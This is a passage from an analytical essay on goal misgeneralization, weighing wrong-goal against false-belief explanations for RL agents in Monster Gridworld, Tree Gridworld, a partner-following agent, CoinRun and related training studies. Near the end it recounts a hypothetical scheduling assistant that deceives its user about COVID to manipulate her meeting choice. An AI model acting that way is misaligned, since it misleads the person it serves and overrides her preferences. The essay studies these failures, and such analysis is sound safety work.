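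The goal reading also has some trouble here. An agent that wanted as many keys as possible and understood the screen would know that it already had these keys. Its behavior better fits a cruder description, that it heads for anything that looks like a key. Since it has no memory, it also can't notice that it has been failing for a long time.

Langosco and colleagues say only that this happened occasionally, so it weakly supports the goal reading. The rest of the evidence from Keys and Chests hardly favours either reading.

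### Shields when there are no monsters

In Monster Gridworld, one of the games in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it around a 14-by-14 grid. The game starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple. It loses 1 point if a monster catches it when it has no shield, and the monster can strike again on the next step. If the agent has a shield when it is caught, the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent can carry up to ten shields. It can't rely on running away, because each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn.

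The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. For each length, they trained ten agents from different random starting points, for at least 3 billion steps each. They discarded the best and worst of the ten and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

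The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. According to the captions of the videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, the 25-step agents kept collecting many extra shields even after all the monsters were gone. By then, the agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random, which suggests that they no longer sought them out.

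The agents created the unfamiliar situation themselves by surviving past step 25 and destroying the monsters. The rules of the game stayed the same for the test.

Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the training episodes, from preferring shields to apples only when there are monsters, as the designers intended, to always preferring shields. The agents trained on 25 steps fell somewhere in between, since they collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

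### Does the agent expect the monsters to return?

A false belief about the present is an unlikely explanation. The agent sees the whole grid in four layers, apparently one for each kind of thing on the board. When the last monster disappears, one layer becomes empty. In CoinRun, an agent might fail to recognise a coin against an unfamiliar background, but this grid has no background to confuse it.

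The agent also couldn't have an outdated belief that shields earn points, because that belief would have been false from the start. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent got points for apples in training and never for picking up a shield.

So the outdated belief would have to be about the future. The agent might want to get apples and avoid attacks, but expect more monsters to arrive. To see what this belief would justify, suppose each of the five destroyed monsters has an even chance of returning once. For each returning monster, the agent loses 3 points in repeated attacks unless it has a shield ready. The first shield is useful if at least one monster returns, the second if at least two do, and so on.

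| Shield | Chance that the agent will need it | Expected points saved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97% | 2.9 |
| Second | 81% | 2.4 |
| Third | 50% | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 19% | 0.6 |
| Fifth | 3% | 0.1 |
| Sixth | 0% | 0 |

An apple is worth 1 point, so this agent should prefer a shield to an equally close apple only until it has three shields. A more pessimistic agent would want more, but no agent can use more than ten, since it can't carry more. On the belief reading, the agent should therefore stock up on shields and then switch to apples. If it keeps collecting many extra shields, its behavior fits this prediction poorly, unless it expects wave after wave of monsters.

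Training gave the agent no reason to expect that it would need spare shields later. When it used a shield on a monster, there was one fewer monster for the rest of the episode. A new episode with five new monsters began every 25 steps, but the agent experienced each episode separately, and a shield left over from one did not increase its reward in the next.

The agent might also have an outdated belief about how long episodes last, but that would make its behaviour harder to explain. If it expected the game to end at about step 25, it should have become less interested in shields as that step approached, because an apple gives a reward immediately, while a shield helps only if a monster attacks before the end.

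The forum post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes designing the game with this result in mind. It explains that the agent was expected to keep collecting shields because shields had been much more important than apples in training. This explanation fits both readings, since an agent could respond to the importance of shields by valuing them or by expecting to need them.

The team also had to adjust the game quite a bit to get a clear result. In an early version, the agents learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is.

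Monster Gridworld moderately favours the wrong-goal reading. The agent can see that there are no monsters, and training gave it no grounds for the belief that would justify collecting shields anyway. Still, it may just have learned to head for shields, and to do so a little less when there are fewer monsters, without wanting them in any rich sense.

### Felling the last tree

The same team first planned Tree Gridworld as a never-ending version of Monster Gridworld. They struggled to find a learning method that worked, and their agents typically failed even to collect shields, so they removed the shields and made the game about felling trees.

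The game takes place on a grid of 10 by 10 squares that starts with ten trees. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it fells. If there are fewer than ten trees, a new one may appear on a random empty square, with probability

$$r = \max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of trees still standing, $n_{\max}$ is 10, $r_{\max}$ is 0.3 and $r_{\min}$ is one in a million. The formula gives these values:

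| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree at each step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 8 | 27.5% | 3.6 steps |
| 5 | 22.4% | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

The agent can cut down most of the trees and still get new ones fairly quickly. But if it cuts down the last tree, it will wait a million steps on average for another.

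The agent in this game keeps learning as it plays, with no separate training stage, and nobody resets the grid. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* argues that one can treat the agent's current behavior as the test and all its earlier behavior as the training.

At first, the agent moved at random and rarely cut down a tree, so there were usually ten. As it improved, it earned more reward and fewer trees remained. It kept cutting them down even when only one, two or three were left, and most of the grids ended up bare. Shah and colleagues describe the agent's goal as cutting down trees as fast as possible. The intended goal was to cut them down sustainably. Until trees became scarce, the agent had been so slow that getting faster always increased its reward, so its experience fitted both goals equally well.

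The agent could also reasonably have concluded, falsely, that a new tree appears every three or four steps whatever it does. While it was clumsy, it mostly saw grids that were nearly full, and the regrowth rate barely changes between eight trees and nine. If the belief were true, felling the last tree would do no harm, so an agent that believed it and wanted as much wood as possible over the long run would fell trees as fast as it could.

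The goal reading requires an agent that understands regrowth and fells the last tree anyway, because it wants wood now. How impatient would it have to be? Let $\gamma$ be its discount factor, and ignore the time it spends walking. If it fells the last tree, it gets 1 point and then practically nothing. It could instead wait for a second tree, fell that one, and keep repeating this. With a regrowth chance of $r = 0.087$ per step, the second plan is worth

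$$\frac{r\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Waiting is worth more than 1 point whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.92, so a well-informed agent would cut down the last tree only if each step of delay reduced a reward's value by at least 8%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting would be worth about 8.6 points, and cutting down the last tree would be a serious mistake.

In the run-up to the collapse, an impatient agent and a misinformed agent would both cut down every tree they could reach, so the agent's behaviour fits either description equally well.

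### Why doesn't the recovery settle it?

After a long period with almost no reward, the agent learned not to cut trees when only one to three were left. The forests grew back and its reward recovered. By the end, it mostly cut trees only when there were at least seven, and the grids usually had between six and nine. Shah and colleagues show one randomly chosen run in detail and report the same pattern in others.

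We should expect the agent to recover on either reading, because further training can change goals as well as beliefs. The belief reading predicts that the agent discovers how regrowth works and changes its plans. But when a single tree is left, felling it brings 1 point and then a very long wait, while leaving it brings more trees and more points later. Training therefore favours leaving the tree, and a network could come to do so in several ways, such as by estimating regrowth better, giving more weight to later points, or just learning to avoid trees that stand alone.

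We also can't tell from how long the agent took to recover whether it had a wrong goal or an outdated belief. Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the game at once. If every copy were bare, a new tree would appear in one of them about once every 3,900 steps. The agent had very little to learn from, so its slow recovery needn't mean that its belief or goal was hard to change.

The slow recovery raises the question of whether this case meets the capability requirement in Shah and colleagues' own definition. At the time of the collapse, the agent could fell trees well but had never needed to limit its felling. Shah and colleagues list its relevant capability as felling trees at a given speed, which is only part of what sustainable felling requires.

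In another version of the game, $r_{\min}$ was set to zero, so trees could never grow back once the grid was bare. The agent again cut down every tree, and never recovered. Even an agent that understood its mistake perfectly would still have had no trees, so the failure to recover doesn't show that the agent's goal resisted correction.

They also measured how eager the agent was to fell trees at different stages, using a score they call affinity:

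$$a_n = \frac{\rho_n^{\pi}-\rho_n^{b}}{\rho_n^{g}-\rho_n^{b}}$$

Here $\rho_n^{\pi}$ is the agent's reward over 200 steps on a grid with $n$ trees, $\rho_n^{b}$ is that of an agent moving at random, and $\rho_n^{g}$ is that of an agent that always goes for trees. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it fells trees as greedily as possible.

In these measurements, a new tree appeared as soon as the agent cut one down, so it had no reason to hold back. Yet the recovered agent scored close to 0 on grids with one to six trees. It may have now had the opposite outdated belief, that cutting down trees would thin the forest, or it may have come to prefer leaving sparse forests alone. Since it rarely cut down a tree on these grids, it rarely saw that a new one would appear at once.

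The best argument for the belief reading is that the reward counts only felled trees, and sustainability matters because it leads to more of them. An agent that wants as much wood as possible over time would spare the last tree without any further goal if it knew how trees grow back, but it had little chance to learn this before the collapse. On the goal reading, the agent would have to be severely impatient. Tree Gridworld therefore favours the belief reading, but only slightly, because there is no direct evidence that the network estimated regrowth at all. It may just have learned to go to the nearest tree and fell it.

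## Does the partner-following agent still trust its partner?

In the last of the standard games, an agent follows its partner from one wrong place to the next and loses a point at each. It keeps following despite plenty of feedback, whereas the agent that cut down its last tree had almost none to learn from afterward.

### An order the agent can't see

DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team built this agent and described it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). They wanted an agent that could pick up a task by watching someone else do it. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world of bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres repeatedly in a hidden order that the game picks at random. The first sphere it enters always earns 1 point. After that, the agent gains 1 point for each sphere it enters in the right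 order and loses 1 for each sphere it enters out of order. After a mistake, it carries on as if the wrong sphere had been its first.

The reverse of the right order pays just as well. With $n$ spheres, an agent that picks an order at random is therefore right with probability

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

which is one in three for four spheres and one in 12 for five.

During training, a scripted partner that knew the order appeared and vanished at random within each episode. To do well, the agent had to follow the partner when it was there and remember the order when it wasn't. The agent has a memory of 512 numbers, and at every step it receives the reward from the previous step.

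The team measured how much the agent gained from its partner with a score they call cultural transmission:

$$CT = \frac{A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}}-2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the number of points the partner earns in an episode. The other terms are the agent's points when the partner is there throughout, for the first half only, and not at all. Suppose the partner earns 20 points. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing would earn 20, 10 and 0 points in those three cases, which gives a score of 0.75. An agent that also remembers perfectly would score 1, and an agent that ignores its partner would score 0.

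In one run in a small, empty world with four spheres, this score rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, then to nearly 1 as it learned to remember, and then fell back towards 0 as it learned to find the order by trial and error without help. The team wanted to study imitation, so they prevented that last stage when they trained their best agent. They widened the range of tasks when the score went above 0.85 and narrowed it when the score fell below 0.75, to make sure that learning from the partner always earned more reward than working alone. The resulting agent couldn't solve the task by itself.

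### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues heard about this agent from someone on the team that built it. Unlike most of their examples, the agent was not designed to show goal misgeneralization.

The tests used worlds of 32 by 32 metres with obstacles and five spheres. The partner now stayed for the whole episode. It was either an expert, a bot that behaved at random, or an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds. With the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert. With the anti-expert, it kept following and scored far worse than it would have by acting at random or doing nothing, which usually earns 0 or 1 point.

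The Cultural General Intelligence Team had already seen similar behaviour in individual episodes. In one, the partner showed the right order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent kept following the partner. In another, the partner showed a wrong order and left halfway through, and the agent repeated the wrong order alone.

The team also tested partners that were clumsy but well informed, by adding random noise to their movements. The agent hadn't encountered this noise in training, but it could still follow with up to 50% noise and remember the route afterwards with up to 30%. Following was sensible here because the clumsy partner was still heading for the right spheres, so we can't tell from this test whether the agent can spot a partner that is heading for the wrong ones.

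### The case for a false belief

The belief reading fits this agent better than it fits any of the others. The outdated belief is simply that the partner knows the order. Partners varied in their speed and in how often they vanished, but in every training episode they followed the right order. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent also has a memory and can see its own past rewards, so it could in principle revise the belief within an episode.

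The team's explanation fits this reading. They find it "unsurprising" that the agent follows a bad partner, because it trained only with near-perfect experts, and they suggest training with a wider range of partners.

The agent's memory for routes also counts against the simplest version of the goal reading, in which the agent just wants to stay close to its partner. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the peer-reviewed version of the work, describes a test of ten 900-step periods, with the partner present only in the first. The agent kept solving the task for several periods after the partner had left, although its training episodes had lasted only two periods. An agent that wanted points and thought the partner had shown it how to get them would do this, but an agent that only wanted to stay close to its partner would have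 no reason to.

But *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the unintended goal more broadly, as imitating the demonstration. An agent can imitate from memory, so this goal also explains why the agent repeated the wrong order after its partner had gone. Both readings therefore fit everything the agent did in training, with or without a partner in view. Their predictions should differ once the penalties start.

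### How many penalties should it take?

A reasonable agent would quickly stop trusting a bad partner, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that an agent following a good partner still enters one sphere in 16 by mistake and gets a penalty. If the partner is always wrong, the agent gets a penalty at every sphere after the first. A penalty is then 16 times more likely with a bad partner than with a good one, so by Bayes' rule each penalty multiplies the odds that the partner is bad by 16.

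| Prior chance that the partner is bad | After 1 penalty | After 3 penalties | After 8 penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000002% | 0.0004% | 81% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that began with a prior of 1 in 1,000 that its partner is bad should think the partner is probably bad after three penalties. With a prior of 1 in a billion, it should need eight penalties to reach the same conclusion. With a prior of zero, it will never change its mind, because zero multiplied by 16 is still zero.

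We can roughly estimate how much trust the training justified. The Cultural General Intelligence Team trained the agent for more than 300 hours, at about 4 million steps an hour, in episodes of 1,800 steps, which comes to about 670,000 episodes. If the partner was reliable in all of them, then by Laplace's rule the odds that the next partner will be reliable are about 670,000 to 1, and five penalties would be enough to overturn those odds.

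*Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates the intended behaviour with an agent that starts to explore after its first penalty. Given these numbers, exploring that early would be hasty. An agent with so much experience of good partners should keep following its partner despite the first few penalties, and doing so would not indicate a wrong goal.

Twenty penalties should be enough to end the agent's trust, however. In a flat world of the same size with five spheres, a scripted expert averaged 23.5 points per episode, so it entered at least that many spheres. An agent following a bad partner at a similar pace would collect about 22 penalties, though perhaps fewer in a world full of obstacles. To keep trusting its partner after 22 penalties, it would need a prior probability of a bad partner below about 1 in 300 trillion trillion. The agent couldn't meet enough good partners in any realistic amount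 of training to justify a prior that low.

The penalties even contain enough information to work out the right order. Five spheres, A to E, have 12 possible orders, counting each order and its reverse as one. Suppose the partner leads the agent from A to C, and the agent loses a point. A and C therefore aren't neighbours in the right order, which leaves six possibilities. A penalty for going from C to E leaves two, and a penalty for going from E to B leaves only A, B, C, D, E. An agent that wanted points and understood the rules could therefore learn the whole order from three penalties, although nothing in training taught the network to reason like this.

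### Whose mistake is a penalty?

The calculation assumes that the agent considers a bad partner possible. There were no bad partners in training, so when the agent got a penalty with its partner in view, it had made a mistake itself, perhaps by touching one sphere on the way to another.

During training, the right response to a penalty was to get back behind the partner. Under the rules of the game, an agent that did so would receive at most one more penalty before it started earning points again. Training may therefore have taught the agent to follow more closely after a penalty. With an anti-expert as its partner, an agent that learned this would stay on the wrong route until the episode ended.

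This is still a version of the belief reading. The agent wants points, believes its partner is right, and blames the penalties on its own mistakes. This version also makes the agent's persistence less strange, because the agent is drawing the conclusion that was correct in training rather than simply ignoring the evidence.

This explanation is harder to apply to the agent that repeated a wrong order alone. With no partner to rejoin, the agent could only conclude that it had misremembered the order. That should have made it less willing to repeat the order, but it kept doing so. The evidence is a plot of a single episode, so we don't know how often this happens or whether the agent would eventually have stopped.

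Bhoopchand and colleagues say that this sort of training builds "approximately Bayes-optimal" cultural transmission into the network's weights. They base this on work by Mikulik and colleagues on much simpler tasks. If the description is right, it explains the agent's persistence. Training included no bad partners, so an agent that was optimal for its training would give bad partners a probability of zero, and no number of penalties would change that.

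### Nowhere else to turn

The agent might keep following a partner it no longer trusted, because following was the only thing it knew how to do. The team had deliberately kept it from learning to find the order alone.

Such an agent could still have avoided the spheres. Agents trained without a partner learned to do so, because choosing a sphere at random was more likely to lose a point than to earn one. But the partner-following agent could usually earn points in training by following its partner, so it may never have learned to avoid the spheres.

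This affects whether the case meets Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which excludes an agent that nobody could quickly tune to do the intended task. They list two capabilities for this agent, traversing the environment and imitating another agent. Neither would let the agent find the right order when its partner is wrong.

In the small, empty world, an agent that already knew how to follow and remember went on to learn trial and error, while agents that had never had a partner did not. Learning to follow apparently made it easier to learn to experiment, which is the kind of head start the definition requires. But that world had four spheres and no obstacles, and the partner was always right. Nobody has shown that the agent in the anti-expert test could learn to do without its partner as easily.

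### Is unshakeable trust any different from a wish to imitate?

If the agent assigns zero probability to its partner being bad, its belief still counts as outdated. But the reason for distinguishing beliefs from goals was that information can correct a belief, and no information the agent receives could correct this one. It will follow a bad partner for as long as an agent that wants to imitate would.

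The difference can still be real for people. A pilgrim with absolute faith in a guide and a tourist who just likes walking behind someone might take the same wrong road. If you asked the pilgrim where the road led, or offered a bet on it, the answers would reveal a belief that the tourist didn't share. The agent, however, can only move around. At least in this game, its trust in the partner affects no other decision that we could use to identify the belief.

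Even here, the two agents could differ in the paths they take. The scripted partner always passes through the centre of each sphere, but touching the edge is enough to earn the point. An agent that wants points and relies on its partner only for the order should learn to take a shorter path that just touches the edges, while an agent that wants to imitate should copy the partner's path as closely as it can. The agent that learned trial and error in the small world eventually used the order more efficiently than its partner, which suggests that it wanted points.

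But unlike the agent in the anti-expert test, that agent had learned to be independent. Bhoopchand and colleagues say they can't tell whether their agents memorise a path through the world or the order of the spheres. Remembering the order would fit the belief reading slightly better, because an agent that wanted points would need to know it. Remembering the path would be closer to plain imitation. In 1,000 trials testing how closely the agent copies, it always completed the route in the direction its partner had shown it, although the opposite direction was worth as many points. Both readings predict this, because an agent that wanted points had nothing to gain by turning round.

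Calling the agent's attitude a belief is therefore defensible, but it isn't very useful unless something in the network responds to evidence about the partner, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't. The published work includes a few clues about whether anything does.

### What the network registers

The network's memory feeds into a layer whose output the Cultural General Intelligence Team call the agent's "belief". The name is only a label, but the team did train a classifier to tell from this output whether the partner was currently visible. The classifier was highly accurate and relied almost entirely on a handful of units, which the team call social neurons.

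These units show that the network tracks whether a partner is present, but not that it tracks whether the partner is any good. The team also scrambled the units' activity, but measured the effect on the classifier, not on where the agent went. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this leaves open whether the agent uses the information.

Another unit, which the team call the goal neuron, is more relevant. It became active whenever the agent entered a sphere and stayed active until the agent left, even when re-entering a sphere earned the agent nothing. When the agent was alone, the unit responded more weakly if the agent received a penalty or went back into the same sphere, but penalties did not weaken the response when the partner was present. The team suggest that the unit's activity reflects anticipation of reward.

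If they are right, this is the best internal evidence for the belief reading. The agent would be expecting a reward at every sphere its partner led it to, however many penalties it had received, as an agent with unshakeable trust should. The network also wouldn't just be disregarding the penalties, since they affect the same unit when the agent is alone.

The evidence is thin, however. The team found the unit by looking for activity that varied a lot over an episode, not activity that predicted reward, and they describe its behaviour in a few episodes. They didn't alter its activity to see whether the agent would act differently, which Mini and colleagues did with the cheese signal in the maze. The unit could instead mark the agent's arrival at a place it was trying to reach. With a partner present, an agent whose goal was to imitate its partner would have succeeded each time it entered the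 sphere its partner had chosen, whether or not it was penalised.

### An extra reason to watch the partner

Besides learning to earn points, the network had to predict where its partner was relative to itself, which complicates both readings. The attention loss, which measures the error in this prediction, had ten times the weight of the main learning objective and applied only when the partner was visible.

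Without this extra task, the agent ignored its partner and scored nothing, so it didn't learn to follow from reward alone. The extra task kept the partner's position prominent in the network's memory, whether or not that position was useful at the time.

On the goal reading, the extra task of predicting the partner's position could help explain why the network learned to pursue the partner and not the points. As *Goal Misgeneralization* notes, there was no explicit reward for following, and a network can predict where its partner is without going there. But a network that always represents its partner's position can easily learn a rule such as "go where the partner goes". On the belief reading, the task helped the agent use its best source of information, because it had to notice the partner before it could learn that the partner knew the order. The task rewarded the agent for accurately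 predicting where the partner was, but not for judging whether the partner was right.

It is still unknown whether this network contains any estimate of its partner's reliability, whether it attributes a penalty to its partner or to itself, and whether it remembers an order that it takes to be correct or just a path to repeat. Its behaviour with the anti-expert fits every combination of these possibilities. That behaviour rules out only an agent that wants points, allows that its partner might be bad, and knows how to do better on its own.

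## What does more varied training show?

An agent that ignores displaced coins has usually never seen one in training, so the obvious remedy is to add training levels that contain them. This often works, but it's less clear whether the added levels correct the agent's belief or replace its goal.

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents and varied how often the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour on levels where its place was always random, and higher percentages helped more.

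The maze agents changed more slowly. As the region that contained the cheese during training grew from size 1 to 16, they got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Shah and colleagues moved the CoinRun coin much less. In one version, each training coin lay 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level. The agent then found coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

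"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" also reports that Monster Gridworld agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. These agents often destroyed all the monsters during training, so they learned what to do once the monsters were gone.

### How much variety should each reading require?

An agent that wants the coin and can see it should need very little variety in training. In the corridor example, seeing the coin elsewhere once divided the agent's odds that the coin was at the far end by 999. If 2% of training coins are elsewhere, those odds start at 49 to 1 and fall to about 20 to 1 against after one sighting, so the agent should go to the coin it sees. It should do the same whenever displaced coins are more common than about one in 1,000, or, if its sight is perfect, whenever they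 occur at all.

If reward shapes the agent's goal, how much the goal changes should depend on how often pursuing the wrong one makes the agent miss a reward. Armstrong and colleagues' crude baseline, which mostly moved right, still got the coin in about 55% of levels. If an agent that ignores coins does about as well, moving the coin in 2% of levels makes it miss a reward in only about 0.9% of levels. A goal that changed in proportion to these missed rewards would barely shift.

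The large improvement at 2% therefore seems to favour the belief reading, but there are two reasons to doubt this. In the other 98% of levels, wanting the coin and wanting the end lead to the same actions, so nothing pushes the agent back towards wanting the end. And a small penalty from the 2% can add up over a long training run.

Levels where the agent misses the coin may also take up more than their share of training, because the agent stays at the wall until time runs out. If an ordinary level takes 100 steps and one with a missed coin takes 1,000, the 0.9% of levels with missed coins would make up about 8% of the agent's experience.

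The Monster Gridworld result is also consistent with both readings. Monsters were almost always present for the first 25 steps, but an agent in a 100-step episode could spend much of the remaining time without them. That much contrary experience should change a wrong goal as well as an outdated belief.

### Why did the coin lesson spread further than the cheese lesson?

The behavior of the agent trained on coins in the last 20% of the level is hard to explain if the original agent failed because of a belief about the coin's location. An agent that had learned "the coin is near the end" should still run past a coin in the middle. The result fits better if the original agent failed to recognize coins away from the wall, or if the more varied training gave the agent a new goal of getting coins.

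Under either explanation, we would expect the same from the maze agents, but they learned to fetch cheese near the corner and still neglected it elsewhere. The most likely reason is that a CoinRun agent sees only its surroundings, so a coin in the middle of a level can look much like a coin near the end, and a network that learns to fetch one will probably fetch the other. The maze agent sees the whole maze, so its network can easily learn to treat cheese in one corner differently.

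In those mazes, training penalized the agent only for going to the corner square and ignoring the cheese, not for going to the top right region first and looking for cheese there. So we would expect behaviour shaped by reward to change slowly, as it did. An agent that simply wanted cheese, and had learned to see it, should have fetched it wherever it was.

### Why retraining changes goals and beliefs together

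When an agent happens to collect a displaced coin during training, the resulting weight change could make the network better at recognizing coins, more likely to expect them in odd places, or more strongly drawn to them. All these changes earn the same reward, and the training method can't select among them. Because expected utility is probability multiplied by value, we can't tell from successful retraining which of the two was too low.

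The same would be true of the partner-following agent if it trained with a wider range of partners, as its developers suggested. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes this as a way to encourage "selective" cultural transmission. If one training partner in 1,000 were bad, an agent that wanted points should stop trusting a bad partner after about three penalties, as calculated earlier. An agent that wanted to imitate could also learn to stop imitating when the penalties began, because imitation would sometimes lose it points in training.

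In practice, one bad partner in 1,000 might be too few. Avoiding about 22 penalties in one episode out of 1,000 improves the average score by only 0.022 points per episode, while following a good partner earns about 23 points. Ordinary training could easily miss such a small gain.

### How rare can the revealing levels be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much variety ordinary training needs. They mixed levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for the same behaviour with levels where the two usually conflict. The share of conflicting levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and they also tested training with no conflicting levels and with only conflicting levels.

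The experiments used three games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the cheese and dish could be anywhere. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels were conflicting in the corner game and Keys and Chests, and until about 1% were in the dish game. The failing agents still did well at the proxy goal, so they hadn't just lost their skills.

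This is strong evidence against the explanation that the agents had an outdated belief about the cheese's location. One of the grids they observed showed only the cheese, so they had no visual noise to allow for. An agent that wanted the cheese should have fetched it if even one training maze in 100,000 had taught it that cheese can move. Instead, going to the corner had to reduce reward far more often during training before agents learned to fetch the cheese. The dish game is even clearer evidence against such a belief, because the dish had no usual place.

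The networks may never have learned to use the cheese grid properly, but another result suggests that they learned to do so bit by bit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze and moved the cheese to 122 different positions. As the share of conflicting levels in training rose, the agent succeeded with more of these positions. Someone who discovers that cheese can move should look for it everywhere, so this looks more like a habit that reward extends from place to place. However, the result comes from only one trained agent per setting.

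### Searching for levels the agent gets wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried to prevent the failure by choosing levels according to regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score:

$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $V$ is its expected discounted reward. An agent that goes to the corner has high regret if the cheese is elsewhere and close to zero regret if the cheese is there. A program that searches for high-regret levels will therefore pick out the conflicting ones, even if nobody has specified the proxy goal.

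One method stores the highest-regret levels it has found and trains the agent only on these. A more advanced method also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the changed versions if the agent does badly on them. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into a conflicting one, so the method still had to find at least one conflicting level by chance.

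The more advanced method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was conflicting, if the program could calculate the best possible score exactly. In a further test, it worked even when the original mixture had no conflicting levels, if it could create them by changing other levels.

Calculating the best possible score exactly is usually impractical, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the best score the agent had achieved on the level. This worked less well, and in Keys and Chests the advanced method did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely score highly by chance when there are few chests, so the estimate can make a level look hard when the agent is playing it badly.

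Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that keeping worst-case regret low prevents goal misgeneralization. If the agent can see the whole level, a perfect policy has no regret on any level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum therefore loses at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels it later faces. The result assumes that the level-choosing program can reach every relevant level and that the reward is correct on those levels.

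The proof holds whether the agent has a wrong goal or an outdated belief, because regret measures only lost reward. The cause matters more when the agent can't see everything, because an agent that wants points but doesn't know which spheres to visit will have some regret however well it reasons. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that their guarantee weakens in such cases, since the program may concentrate on levels where no agent could do well without more information.

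### What happens to the old goal?

Later training may not replace what the agent learned before. Brown and Young studied this with their object-seeking maze agents. They trained 12 agents to find one object each, then trained copies of each agent on eight objects, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. The 276 test pairs included objects with a colour and shapes that no agent had trained to find.

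The agent usually stayed attracted to the first object's features, even those the second object lacked. If the objects shared a feature, the agent became more attracted to it and learned to value the second object's other feature much less.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a weight, and an object's score is the sum of its features' weights. In a simplified version, training on an object raises the weights of its colour and shape equally until its score reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all weights start at 0.

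| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Score of red cross | Score of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After both stages, this agent still prefers the red cross, even though the red ring was its most recent goal. By the choice formula given earlier, it would pick the cross about 73% of the time. It values rings less than an agent trained only on red rings does, because red already accounted for half the reward when its training on rings began.

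The full model also lets agents learn some features faster than others and confuse one feature with another. It has 57 settings, shared across 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one kind of network, so we don't know how widely these patterns hold.

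Like the scores, the weights could reflect either wants or expectations of reward. The model predicts behaviour in new mazes, but this doesn't show which interpretation is right. Brown and Young drew on theories of how animals learn to associate cues with rewards, and it is natural to think of that learning in terms of expectations.

The results matter for repairing an agent because later training can add a new attraction without removing the old one. They may overstate the problem for CoinRun, though, since levels with displaced coins do penalize running to the end.

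### Would a better understanding of the world make things worse?

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) see a danger in improving an agent's abilities while leaving its goal unchanged. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' summary, the agent would use its greater abilities to pursue the wrong goal, which could lead to worse outcomes. A better world model would be one such improvement.

The partner-following game shows when this is right. Suppose a slow agent follows a bad partner and gets 11 penalties in an episode, while an agent that moves twice as fast gets 22. The table shows what happens if the faster agent also learns that one partner in 1,000 is bad.

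| What the agent wants | Penalties when slow | When fast | When fast and better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To imitate its partner | 11 | 22 | 22 |
| To earn points | 11 | 22 | About 3 |

Greater speed makes both agents do more damage. The extra knowledge helps only the agent that wants points, because that agent now has a reason to stop following its partner. So if the fault is a false belief, improving the agent reduces the damage, but only if the improvement corrects that belief. An agent that understood obstacles better but still trusted every partner would incur penalties sooner.

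Extra knowledge can make a system with the wrong goal more harmful. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the imaginary scheduling assistant knows that its user wants a video call during the pandemic. It also knows what would persuade her to meet at a restaurant instead, so it tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. An assistant that wanted to follow her preferences, but had been wrong about them, would arrange the call once it knew she wanted one.

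### Keeping several possibilities open

To handle situations that training didn't settle, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the policies that did well in training and asking a human whenever those policies disagree. This doesn't depend on which reading is right, because the policies could differ in their goals or in their beliefs. But an agent that required complete agreement might ask constantly, and one that weighted the policies by their probability would depend heavily on its prior.

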